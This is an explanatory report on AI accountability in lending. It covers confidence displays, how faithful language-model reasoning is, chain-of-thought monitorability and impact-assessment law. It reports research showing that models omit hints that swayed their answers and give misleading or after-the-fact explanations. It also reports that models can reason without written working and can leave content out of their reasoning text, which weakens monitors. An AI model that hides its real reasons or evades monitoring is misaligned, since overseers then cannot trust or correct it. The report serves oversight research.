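The Home Office has bought a replacement algorithm, which it says can run at settings with no significant difference between groups. In November 2026 it also announced an independent watchdog for police use of such technology (*Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology*, 2026). A better algorithm would ease the conflict between finding suspects and treating groups equally, but someone will still have to choose its threshold.

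### Whether displayed confidence helps reviewers

Operators often show reviewers the system's confidence, hoping they will follow the system when its confidence is high and think harder when it is low. In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration in AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2020), Zhang, Liao and Bellamy asked online participants to predict from census data whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. Participants who saw the model's confidence relied on the model more when its confidence was high and less when it was low, but their final decisions were not significantly more accurate. They tended to find the same cases difficult as the model did, so when they rejected its uncertain predictions, their own were no better.

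Bansal, Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2021) obtained a better result in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, where people judged the sentiment of reviews and answered law school admission questions with an AI system that was about as accurate as they were. Advice with a confidence score improved their accuracy, and adding explanations did not improve it further. However, Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant effect of displayed confidence in their pooled analysis of many studies.

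In *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration* (2024), Li, Yang and colleagues found that people followed an overconfident system too often and an underconfident one too seldom, and had trouble detecting either fault unaided. Telling participants about the miscalibration helped them notice it, but also made them distrustful, and they ignored some good advice. An operator can't expect its reviewers to discover that flags shown with 80% confidence are right only half the time. The operator has to check the accuracy of these figures itself, including any percentage that a language model states about its own answer.

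Prediction sets, which list the likely answers for a case, are an alternative to percentages. In a randomised trial reported in *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui, Kumar and Vouitsis, 2024), participants who saw sets that varied in size with the model's uncertainty were more accurate than those who saw fixed-size sets with the same coverage, meaning the same share of sets that contained the right answer. But *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact* (Cresswell, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) found that sets may help people more with cases from some groups than from others. Calibrating each group separately to equalise coverage made this disparity worse, because groups whose cases are harder to predict then need larger sets, which are less useful to the reader. Sets of similar size for every group reduced the disparity but gave up equal coverage.

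What reviewers see with a case also matters. In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (2022), Bondi, Koster and colleagues had people classify wildlife camera photographs that an AI system had passed on because it was unsure. Participants were most accurate when they knew that the system had deferred to them but did not see its prediction. If this carries over to lending, a loan officer should know that the applicant's case is uncertain and form a view before seeing the 0.30.

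Some researchers have suggested adjusting the displayed confidence to influence the reviewer. Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022) observed that people often give good advice too little weight. In *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, they made a model appear more confident than it was, and participants' final answers improved on several tasks. An operator that did this would also need to keep the original probabilities, because a regulator who checked the displayed ones against outcomes would find them deliberately inaccurate.

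## What language models report about their own reasoning and certainty

Suppose the lender replaces its scoring model with a language model. For each application, the new system reads the form, bank statements and credit report, then writes out some reasoning, a decision with a short reason for the applicant, and a confidence figure, such as 85%. The explanation and the figure may not reflect what produced the decision. A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, choosing from the tokens that its training has made likely in that context. After a refusal, it is likely to write a sensible reason for refusing, whether or not that reason influenced the decision. LIME and SHAP have faults, but they do run the model on altered inputs to see how its output changes.

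A chain of thought is reasoning text that a model writes before it answers. It may be better evidence of how the model reached its answer than an explanation written afterwards, because each new token depends on the text so far, so the reasoning can contribute to the answer. But the model may leave out something that influenced the answer or include a step that had no effect. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) also points out that the same input can produce different answers and explanations on different runs.

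### Tests with planted hints

Researchers cannot look up a model's real reasons for an answer, so they supply a reason themselves and check whether the model reports it. They ask a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a wrong answer, such as a remark that a professor favours option C. If the model switches to C, the hint presumably caused the change, and the researchers check whether the reasoning text mentions it. The faithfulness rate is the proportion of switched answers whose reasoning text mentions the hint.

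In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at the AI developer Anthropic used six kinds of hint to test whether models mention hints that change their answers. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of the answers that the hint had changed, and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 did so in 39%. Reasoning text that omitted the hint tended to be longer than text that mentioned it, so longer reasoning text is not necessarily more complete.

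*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) ran a similar test on 12 open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. The hints changed 10,276 answers. The rate ranged from 39.7% for the worst model to 89.9% for the best. Model size did little to predict it, but the kind of hint mattered a good deal.

| Hint | Answers changed | Reasoning text mentioned the hint |
|---|---|---|
| The model gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% |
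| An expert believes this answer | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| Data attached to the question contain this answer | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| The grading system expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| Someone obtained this answer without authorisation | 3,232 | 79.4% |

The two hints that models mentioned least often have obvious counterparts in a loan file: a previous refusal and a note from a loan officer who doubts the applicant.

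Faithfulness rates depend heavily on how researchers measure them. Young used a language model to judge each text, which gave a main figure of 69.7% across all models, but a second procedure gave 82.6% for the same texts. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, almost twice its result in Anthropic's test. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, a broader definition of acknowledgement and possible updates to the model. A developer that reports a single faithfulness rate therefore tells a regulator very little unless it also describes the test.

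Young also compared the reasoning text with the answer shown to the user. A rough keyword search found the hint in about 87.5% of reasoning texts but only 28.6% of answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. The instructions asked the models only to choose an option, so some of this gap may reflect short answers. Even so, the applicant's letter is an answer, so a regulator who sees only the letter may miss influences recorded in the reasoning text.

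*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found unfaithful reasoning even without artificially planted hints. One sign is that a model gives the same answer to two logically contradictory questions and argues for it differently each time. Models trained to reason at length were more faithful, though not perfectly so.

Most hint tests also put the hint in the user's message, whereas the lender's system would fetch a credit report from elsewhere. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies*, tested whether this matters. They gave 15 open-weight models information about a user's preferences, for instance that the user is liberal or conservative, either in the message or in a file that a tool returned. The wording was identical. When the answer followed the preference, every model was less likely to record a decision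 to tailor it if the information had come from the tool. They also calculated how often an influence went unrecorded:

$$\text{unrecorded influence}=\text{share of answers that follow the preference}\times(1-\text{share of those that record it})$$

In all 15 models, influences from tool results went unrecorded more often than influences from the user's message, by 3 to 21 percentage points. An instruction to name the source of every relevant piece of information narrowed the gap in seven models and widened it in four. In four of the seven, the gap narrowed mainly because more influences from the user's message went unrecorded. These figures are for political preferences rather than credit reports, so they may not carry over to lending, but a lender cannot fix the problem just by telling its model to cite its sources.

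### What the explanations do predict

All these tests look for failures. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, instead asked whether a model's explanation helps an observer predict what the model will do in a similar case, which is close to what a refused applicant wants to know. The observers were five other language models. Each saw a case and the decision, then predicted the decision on a second case that differed in one or two features, once without the explanation and once with it. The measure is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

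$$\mathrm{NSG}=\frac{\text{accuracy with explanation}-\text{accuracy without}}{1-\text{accuracy without}}$$

If an explanation raises accuracy from 80% to 84%, it has provided 4 of the 20 points possible, or 20%. Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of cases from health, business and ethics, this share ranged from 11% to 37%. A model's own explanations also helped more than a different model's explanations of the same decision, even when the other model was stronger, so they seem to contain some information about the model that an outsider could not have guessed.

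But between 5% and 15% of explanations, depending on the model, led all five observers to the wrong prediction. In one dilemma, the answer from OpenAI's GPT-5.2 was to let a car hit four men rather than swerve into four women, and its explanation cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, its answer was to swerve. About a quarter of the applicants in the lender's trial scored above its threshold, which would mean 2,500 refusals a year. If 7% of the explanations were this misleading, about 175 people a year would receive one, with no warning in the letter.

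Mayne and colleagues found little sign that models were hiding social bias. When models predicted people's incomes from census data, misleading explanations were more common if education or occupation differed between the two cases, but not if sex, race or age did. They suggest that models mostly have trouble describing how they use the features that matter most. That is still a problem for a lender, since it has to report those features.

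### Reasoning text as a record that may not last

Reasoning text can be useful even if it is incomplete. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell from a system's actions, outputs and other evidence what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) measures two conditions for monitorability, legibility (a person can follow the text) and coverage (the text contains all the reasoning needed for the answer). A text can meet both conditions and still be unfaithful if it sets out a complete argument that the model did not use.

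*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) warned that the evidence provided by models' reasoning text might disappear as training methods change. For instance, training a model to produce answers that look good may also affect the reasoning text that precedes them. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* still offered some reassurance, reporting that models had little ability to shape their reasoning text on request.

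The findings since then are worse. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that support monitoring are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. AISI's summary, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), draws on tests of models before their release. One test measured how hard a mathematics problem models could solve without writing out their working. According to a Chinese news report by 凤凰网科技, *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, whereas the limit for earlier models was about six minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning text when researchers told them to, although AISI has no figures on how often this happens in ordinary use.

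OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that models reason better without written working as they get better at predicting text in their initial training, and that some changes in architecture have the same effect. Later training by reward, and training on text that other models wrote, can increase a model's control over its reasoning text. The study describes its two measures as imperfect proxies but concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning text as they become more capable. If so, reasoning text will become weaker evidence even if no operator or developer intends it.

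Reasoning text is most informative when a model could not have reached the answer without writing it. Weighing an income against a missed payment takes far fewer steps than a 40-minute mathematics problem, so a current model can very likely decide a loan application without writing out any reasoning. The reasoning a lender sees may therefore only justify a decision the model had already reached.

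### Looking inside the model

Researchers can sometimes check a stated reason against the model's internal computation. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) did this with attribution graphs in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They trained a substitute for parts of the model, built from components that each tend to respond to one recognisable concept. For a given prompt, they then traced which components influenced which others, from the input to the answer. They tested the resulting graph by suppressing or boosting some of these components in the original model and checking whether the answer changed as expected.

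"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" (2025) compares Claude 3.5 Haiku's accounts of its arithmetic with attribution graphs, which trace part of the model's internal computation. The model added 36 and 59 along two parallel paths, one for the approximate size of the result and one for its last digit. When asked how it had done this, it described the school method of adding the digits and carrying the one. In another example, a user suggested an answer to a calculation that the model could not do. The graph showed the model working backwards from the suggestion to an intermediate step that would justify it, although the text read like an ordinary calculation.

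Such a result is much stronger evidence than a hint test because it identifies the influence in a particular case and confirms it by intervention. But Lindsey and colleagues report that the method gave them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published examples are the successes. Even then, the graphs capture only part of the computation, and a short prompt can take a person hours to analyse, while a loan file may run to thousands of words. The method also requires access to the model's parameters, which a lender that rents its model does not have. At present, the method could help an expert in a major dispute but could not support 2,500 letters a year.

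### Three sources of a confidence figure

The 85% in the lender's new system is a number the model wrote. The lender can also get the probability the model assigned to the tokens of its answer, and the agreement among its answers when the lender asks the same question several times.

Token probabilities can be very well calibrated. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gave an expected calibration error of 0.007 on a set of multiple-choice questions after the model's initial training, but 0.074 after the further training that made it a helpful assistant. In free text, the probability of an answer is also split between different wordings, such as "she owes $900" and "the debt is $900". And if the model has already written a paragraph in favour of refusal, the token "refuse" becomes almost certain. Its probability then measures whether the decision follows from the paragraph, which may itself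 be wrong.

Asking the model how confident it is is simpler and works with any system. *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) found that for models trained as assistants, stated confidence was often better calibrated than token probabilities. But *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (Xiong, Hu and colleagues, 2023) found that the models it tested were generally overconfident and mostly gave figures between 80% and 100%, in multiples of five, much as people do. On the very difficult questions of *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), the calibration error exceeded 70 percentage points for every model in the original comparison. That figure exaggerates the problem, since the exam's designers kept only questions that leading models had failed. Developers have since replaced the models in all these studies, so the lender would have to measure the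 calibration of its own model.

The third approach is semantic entropy, from *Detecting Hallucinations in Large Language Models Using Semantic Entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024). The operator asks the same question several times, groups the answers by meaning, and calculates how widely they are spread:

$$H=-\sum_{c}p(c)\log p(c)$$

where *p*(*c*) is the share of answers with meaning *c*. Suppose the lender asks ten times how much the applicant owes on her credit card. Seven answers amount to $900, two to nothing and one to $90. With natural logarithms the entropy is 0.80, whereas ten answers with the same meaning would give zero. Across 30 combinations of models and tasks, Farquhar and colleagues used the measure to rank answers by how likely they were to be wrong. It ranked a wrong answer as more uncertain than a right one 79% of the time, compared with about 70% for token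 probabilities that ignored meaning and for a method that asked the model whether its answer was true. (Chance would give 50%.)

Semantic entropy only detects errors that vary from run to run. If the model reads every settled debt as unpaid, all ten answers will be wrong in the same way and the entropy will be zero. The 200 applicants with misread debts would look like the lender's most certain cases. Raw entropy is also not a probability, so the lender would have to compare it with outcomes before using it to choose cases for review.

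### Why models guess

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that the usual way of scoring models encourages confident errors. Some errors begin in the initial training, because a model cannot infer an arbitrary fact, such as an obscure person's birthday, from the patterns in other facts. The model could still reply that it does not know, but most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or an abstention. A guess with a 10% chance of being right therefore earns 0.1 points on average, which is more than abstaining earns. Developers who select and train models to do well on such tests will get models that always guess.

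An OpenAI post that accompanied the paper compared two of the company's models on a test of short factual questions.

| | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Score if a wrong answer costs one point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | −51 |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | −4 |

The older o4-mini scores slightly higher on accuracy, although it gave almost three times as many wrong answers. It ranks lower under any penalty above about 0.04 points per wrong answer.

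Kalai and colleagues propose that tests state a confidence target *t* and deduct *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer, so that answering raises the expected score only if the chance of being right exceeds *t*. At a target of 80%, a wrong answer loses four points. The lender's threshold of 0.20 comes from the same arithmetic. A lender could therefore score candidate models by its own costs, including the cost of a human review when the model abstains, instead of relying on published accuracy. The argument explains why models have an incentive to guess, but it does not establish that better scoring would enable them to identify their own errors reliably, and no scoring rule will make a model abstain on a question that it consistently gets wrong.

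### What the lender could show a regulator

If the applicant complains, the lender should be able to produce the exact version of the model, its instructions, every document it retrieved, the full reasoning text, the answer and any confidence figure. Some of this depends on the developer. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) notes that developers may be reluctant to release raw reasoning text because competitors could train models on it. It proposes giving access to governments, accredited researchers and other qualified outsiders instead.

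They also want developers to publish results from several faithfulness tests, since hint tests mainly detect justifications made up after the fact. Other tests alter the reasoning text to see whether the answer changes, or reword it to see whether performance drops. None of the three developers they examined, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, reports a comprehensive set of tests. The lender can ask for such results when it buys a model, but the results would describe the model in general, not how it handled this applicant.

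The lender can supply better evidence about her case by running her file again with one fact changed, as with the earlier scoring model. Because a language model's answers vary, it needs many runs. These results are invented:

| Change to the applicant's file | Refusals in 100 runs | Original runs in which the reasoning text cited this fact |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92 | n/a |
| Adequate income | 31 | 97 |
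| No missed payment | 24 | 95 |
| Different postcode | 61 | 2 |

The reasoning text almost always cites the applicant's income and missed payment, which did matter. It hardly ever mentions her postcode, yet changing the postcode reduces refusals by 31 percentage points, far more than chance would explain. A regulator who read only the reasoning text would miss a possible case of discrimination. The lender's letter could also violate US law, which requires the stated reasons to describe the factors the lender actually considered.

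In the first row, eight runs in 100 approved the same application, so the lender could run it repeatedly and keep whichever decision it preferred. To rule this out, the lender would have to commit in advance to a number of runs and a rule for combining them, and keep all the results. It also needs the developer to agree to keep the old version of the model available, since nobody can repeat the test on a model the developer has withdrawn.

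The lender would need a calibration table for the language model's stated confidence, like the one for its scoring model. Without such a table, the lender should disregard a confidence figure, such as 85%, that the language model writes.

The lender would have much less to prove if it used the language model only to extract facts from the documents, such as income and unpaid debts, and made the decision by passing those facts to a scoring model that people can read. The explanation of the score would then be faithful because it would come directly from the calculation that produced the score. If the language model recorded a settled debt as unpaid, the letter would list the specific amount, and the applicant could dispute it with a receipt.

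## Impact assessments before and during use

The easiest time for a lender to choose between a language model that makes decisions and one that only reads documents is before it buys either. Switching is expensive once the lender has signed a contract and reorganised its staff around one system, so an impact assessment has to begin before then.

### From environmental statements to algorithms

The form of impact assessments comes from the US National Environmental Policy Act of 1969. Before a federal agency takes a major action that would significantly affect the environment, such as building a dam, it must publish a detailed statement of the likely effects and the alternatives. The public can comment on a draft, and opponents can sue if the final statement is inadequate. However, the US Supreme Court held in *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council* (1989) that the Act lets an agency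 choose a harmful option once it has adequately assessed the effects.

Lawmakers borrowed the idea of impact assessments for privacy law. A 2002 US statute requires federal agencies to assess the privacy effects of new information systems. The GDPR requires companies and public bodies to assess any processing of personal data that is likely to pose a high risk to people's rights. If the risk would remain high despite safeguards, the organisation must consult the data protection authority before it starts processing the data. The GDPR does not require organisations to publish these assessments.

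*Algorithmic Impact Assessments*, by Reisman, Schultz, Crawford and Whittaker (2018) of the AI Now Institute in New York, adapted the form to automated decisions by public agencies. An agency would first publish its own definition of an automated decision system, which should cover systems that affect people's lives but exclude tools such as spell-checkers. It would then give public notice of the systems it uses or plans to buy, and assess their effects on fairness and on particular communities. It would invite comments and give outside researchers continuing access, because some harms appear only during use. People could challenge an inadequate assessment or a harmful system, if necessary before a court or an oversight body. The agency would renew the assessment regularly.

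This design has every element of Bovens's definition of accountability, including a forum that can impose consequences. Most later schemes kept the self-assessment but differ in how much else they kept.

### Canada's questionnaire

Canada built the most detailed impact assessment scheme for government systems. Its rules have applied to all new automated decision systems in federal departments since April 2020, according to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*. They cover any system that makes or supports an administrative decision about a client. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* requires a department to complete an assessment and release the results before it puts such a system into production.

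The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, in its current version of May 2026, describes the assessment as an online questionnaire. The department answers 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation, once at the start of the design phase and again shortly before launch. Each answer earns points. The risk points add up to a raw impact score and the mitigation points to a separate mitigation score.

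Suppose a federal agency wants to use the lender's scoring model for public loans. The last column contains invented scores.

| Area | Questions | Maximum score | Loan model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 | 12 |
| System | 9 | 17 | 8 |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 | 9 |
| Decision | 1 | 8 | 5 |
| Impact | 20 | 52 | 30 |
| Data | 16 | 55 | 27 |
| Raw impact score | 65 | 169 | 91 |
| Consultations | 4 | 10 | 4 |
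| De-risking and mitigation measures | 37 | 67 | 58 |
| Mitigation score | 41 | 77 | 62 |

If the mitigation score is below 80% of its maximum, the raw score stands. If it is 80% or more, the agency deducts 15% from the raw score. Here 62 out of 77 is 80.5%, so the agency gets the deduction:

$$\frac{91}{169}\approx 53.8\%\qquad\qquad 0.85\times 53.8\%\approx 45.8\%$$

The result determines the system's impact level, which determines many of the agency's duties. The most important differences between levels are in the requirements for expert review and human involvement.

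| Level | Score | Expert reviewers | Final decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| I (little or no impact) | 0–25% | None | The system may decide |
| II (moderate) | 26–50% | At least one | The system may decide |
| III (high) | 51–75% | At least one | A person must decide |
| IV (very high) | 76–100% | At least two | A person must decide |

The deduction moves the loan model from level III to level II, so the agency can refuse loans without an employee reviewing the applications. With one mitigation point fewer, the mitigation score would have been 79.2% of the maximum, too low for the deduction, and a person would have had to make every final decision. The same deduction would lower the level of any system with a raw score between 51% and about 59%.

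At every level, the department must also seek legal advice, monitor outcomes and give people some way to challenge decisions. It must update its assessment on a schedule and whenever the system's functions or scope change. Only a new assessment can lower the level, even if the department has carried out the measures required at that level.

The expert review is meant to catch mistakes in the department's answers. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* (2025) tells reviewers to check the answers against the evidence first, and to stop if discrepancies would require a new assessment. They then examine the data, the model, fairness, privacy and security, but do not have to reproduce the system's outputs. The department chooses the reviewers and may pay them, which the guide lists as a possible conflict of interest. The department must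 publish the review or a plain-language summary before launch.

### What the score hides

Because the score is a sum, a system that could cause severe harm can still get a low total if its other answers score low. A system that scored the maximum for both impact and decision, and zero elsewhere, would have 60 points out of 169, or 36%, which would place it at level II. To reach level III, it would need at least 26 more points from factors such as the complexity of the project or the sensitivity of its data. The data section can contribute more points than the section on the system's effects on people.

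A department's score is also lower when it does not know the answer to a question, because the instructions require it to select the option with the lowest score. This is sensible for mitigation questions, where a department gets no credit for a safeguard it does not know about, but on risk questions it rewards a department for not finding out. If the agency did not know the answers to risk questions on which it would otherwise have scored 10 points, its raw score would fall to 81, or 48%. The loan model would then be at level II even without a deduction for mitigation.

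The deduction treats safeguards as interchangeable. A department could earn 62 points from de-risking measures alone and get the full 15% without any points for consultation. Strong privacy protection could also compensate for a poor appeals process, although it does nothing for an applicant who wants to appeal. Many of the mitigation questions concern whether a process exists, such as one for ensuring that data are representative and unbiased. An agency could describe such a process truthfully and still misread the 200 settled debts.

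One defence of the arithmetic is that the score only has to sort systems into four groups, and a crude sum takes less work and is more consistent than asking each department for its own judgement of the risk. The department also has to publish its results, so outsiders can examine more than the total. But peer review starts at level II, so a department that underestimates the risk enough to score level I also avoids having an expert check its answers.

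One of the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* describes a system that helps to prioritise benefit files. Its mitigation score of 29 was too low to earn a deduction, so its raw score of 30 put it at level I. The department therefore didn't need to arrange a peer review, analyse effects by gender and other characteristics, or notify clients. The classification may well be right, since officers still recalculate a claim if the client asks about it. But the order in which officials deal with files can matter a great deal to someone waiting for a payment.

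### Who must assess, and who sees the result

Article 27 of the EU AI Act requires a fundamental rights impact assessment before an operator first uses certain high-risk systems. The duty falls on public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and anyone who uses AI to assess creditworthiness or price life or health insurance. The European version of the lender would have to comply once the high-risk rules apply under the Act's revised timetable. Its assessment would describe how and how often it will use the system, who is likely to be affected, the specific risks to them, how people will oversee the system, and what the lender will do if a risk materialises.

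The lender would send the results to the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act, but would not have to publish them or show them to the applicant. Public authorities must enter a summary in an EU database, but entries for areas such as policing and migration are not public. Article 27 also sets no score and no level of risk at which the operator must abandon its plans.

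The US Office of Management and Budget, which oversees federal agencies for the president, set the current federal rules in *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (memorandum M-25-21, 2025). The rules apply to high-impact AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. The agency must assess the system's purpose and expected benefits, the quality of the data, the effects on privacy and civil rights, and the costs. Someone who did not work on the system must review it, and an official must formally accept the remaining risk. An agency that cannot meet the minimum requirements must stop using the system unless its chief AI officer grants a waiver. Agencies publish lists of their AI uses and summaries of waivers, but the memorandum does not require them to publish the assessments.

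Regulations of the California Privacy Protection Agency, in force since January 2026, require larger private businesses to conduct a risk assessment if they use automated technology to make significant decisions about work, housing, credit, education or health care. The business itself weighs the benefits of the processing against the risks to people's privacy, though the stated goal is to restrict or prohibit processing whose risks outweigh its benefits. Businesses have until the end of 2027 to assess processing that was already under way when the rules took effect. From 2028 they must send the agency summary information, and the agency or the state's attorney general can demand the full reports.

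| | Who assesses | Whether a high risk has a fixed consequence | Who sees the full assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | Federal departments | Yes, more duties at each level | The public sees the final results |
| EU, Article 27 | Public bodies, providers of public services, lenders, life and health insurers | No | The authority receives the results |
| US, M-25-21 | Federal agencies | The agency must stop if it cannot meet the minimum requirements | Officials, unless the agency chooses to publish |
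| California | Private businesses above a certain size | No, the business weighs risks against benefits | Regulators, on request |

If the lender were American, most of these requirements would not apply to it. M-25-21 does not cover it, and California's privacy statute exempts personal information covered by federal financial privacy law, which includes much of what a lender holds about its borrowers. Colorado would have required assessments from private operators, but it removed that duty in 2026. A lender in the United States will therefore often have no legal duty to write an assessment of this kind, although a prudent one may do so for its own purposes.

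### How many assessments operators publish, and what changes

The published assessments cover only a small share of the automated tools that governments use. Redden, a researcher at Western University, compiled a register of such tools in Canadian government from news reports, parliamentary documents and access-to-information requests. In 2024 it listed about 300 tools, nearly all of them federal, while departments had published fewer than 20 assessments. Departments did not necessarily break the rules, since many tools do not make or support decisions about clients, and others predate the directive. But a citizen could not tell which of these reasons applied to a given tool.

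The government had a similar problem when it compiled its first AI register. Besides published assessments, it had to use access-to-information requests, answers to parliamentary questions and other existing records, as the Government of Canada acknowledges. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Report on the third review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making* lists peer review and the timing of publication among the directive's challenges. A revision in June 2025 added more detailed questions and gave departments more space to explain impacts and mitigation, presumably because earlier answers lacked detail. The officials in charge call the tool a work in progress, according to the World Privacy Forum (2024). Because the questions change, scores from different years are not strictly comparable.

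It is harder to tell whether an assessment changed a system, because a published assessment describes the design the department settled on and seldom shows what the department would have built without it. A department might also drop a bad idea early and publish nothing, so the public record could miss the assessments that worked best. Amsterdam did abandon a model for detecting welfare fraud, but only after a live pilot.

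Privacy assessments provide better evidence. In *Privacy Decisionmaking in Administrative Agencies* (2008), Bamberger and Mulligan compared two US departments that planned to put radio chips in travel documents. The same statute required both to assess the effects on privacy. The State Department treated this as a formality, while the Department of Homeland Security, which had a privacy office with its own experts and some independence, did far more serious work. Two cases cannot establish the cause, but they suggest that the quality of an assessment depends heavily on whether anyone inside the organisation has the skill and standing to object.

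An assessment can also serve as evidence in a later court case. South Wales Police assessed the data protection risks of scanning crowds with live facial recognition. In *R (Bridges) v South Wales Police* (2020), the Court of Appeal found the assessment deficient because it wrongly assumed that the scanning did not infringe people's right to privacy. The court also found that the police had never properly investigated whether the software was biased by race or sex, and it ruled their use of the system unlawful. The assessment had not prevented the unlawful use, but it gave the court a written record of what the police had considered. The force later resumed scanning under new policies.

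In 2023, the UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) issued a preliminary enforcement notice to Snap, the company behind Snapchat, for failing to properly assess the risks of a chatbot that many children used. The chatbot stayed available throughout the case, which the ICO closed in 2024 after Snap revised its assessment.

### Selbst on discretion and incentives

In these cases, an outside body could read the assessment and act on it. *An Institutional View of Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (Selbst, 2021) examines what happens when private firms do most of the work themselves. According to Selbst, assessment laws are meant both to make firms consider harm early enough to prevent it and to produce records that regulators and the public can learn from.

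Both aims depend on the firm's own judgement, because regulators know too little about each system to prescribe in detail what to look for. But firms exercise that judgement with their liability and profits in mind. Suppose the lender's data scientist writes that at a score of 0.30 the model turns away seven good borrowers for every three bad ones. The lender's lawyer would see that a plaintiff could quote this sentence, and might suggest "accuracy may vary between applicants" instead. The compliance department then turns the legal questions into a checklist, and staff learn to complete it quickly. Without anyone lying, the lender ends up completing the paperwork and leaving the model unchanged.

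Selbst still sees value in assessments even if they do little to change a firm's behaviour at first. Their records can reveal how an industry builds and tests its systems, which lawmakers need to know before they can write more specific rules. This benefit depends on someone outside the firm reading the records. California's regulator can demand them, but a law that left them in the lender's files would neither change the firm's behaviour nor inform lawmakers.

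Another option is to give firms less discretion. New York City tried this with Local Law 144, which requires employers that use certain automated hiring tools to obtain an independent audit of selection rates by sex and race and to publish a summary. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster, Vecchione and colleagues checked the websites of 391 employers and found only 18 audit reports and 13 of the required notices. The law prescribes the calculation but leaves employers to decide whether their use of a tool falls within its scope. The researchers therefore could not tell whether an employer with no report was breaking the law or had decided that the law did not apply.

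### How an assessment decides what counts as an impact

Even an honest and skilled assessor has to decide what to measure. Metcalf, Moss and colleagues (2021), at the research institute Data & Society, argue in *Algorithmic Impact Assessments and Accountability* that an impact is a measure institutions have agreed to use as a stand-in for the harms people experience. Impacts take shape along with the procedures for holding someone to account for them.

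The lender's assessment would probably include differences in refusal rates between groups, since the lender can calculate them from its own records. It might leave out what happened to the refused applicant next. She may have borrowed from a payday lender at a ruinous rate, or given up a training course she had meant to pay for. The lender has no data on either, so it could report a low impact in good faith, and a regulator who treated the report as a description of harm would be misled.

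*Assembling Accountability* (2021), a Data & Society report, compared impact assessments in several other fields and found that they depend heavily on who takes part. People with direct experience of a harm often have no role in choosing the measures, while consultants and engineers favour effects they know how to quantify. An operator can also improve its score on an established measure without reducing the harm it is meant to track.

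Every measurement is selective, but even an imperfect one gives the forum a standard. A regulator cannot compare 50 lenders using 50 life stories, and Johnson's bridge investigators could only assign responsibility because engineers had already agreed on what to measure. This is a good reason to use measures, but it does not justify any particular choice of them. The Data & Society researchers want to keep assessments but have the people affected help define impacts, so that the measures stay close to the harms. The lender could ask a sample of refused applicants what they did next and add the answers to its assessment, which would cost very little compared with building the model.

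### Outside review of a developer's own assessment

Some AI developers now publish assessments of catastrophic risk and allow outsiders to review them. This practice is an unusually well-documented test of whether outside review can correct for a firm's discretion. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues that its models are unlikely to cause catastrophic harm. Its claims about misalignment, in which a model pursues aims that its developer did not intend, include that models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that severe misalignment is unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that safeguards would probably limit the damage. Anthropic raised its rating of this risk from "very low" in its previous report to "low", according to the blog commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

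METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed that part. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were still limited, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They considered the report far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment and doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if one arose. Because their conclusion rests mainly on limited capabilities, it loses its main support when the models improve.

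The review also shows the value of access to unpublished material. Jurkovic and colleagues read an internal version of the report, and examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

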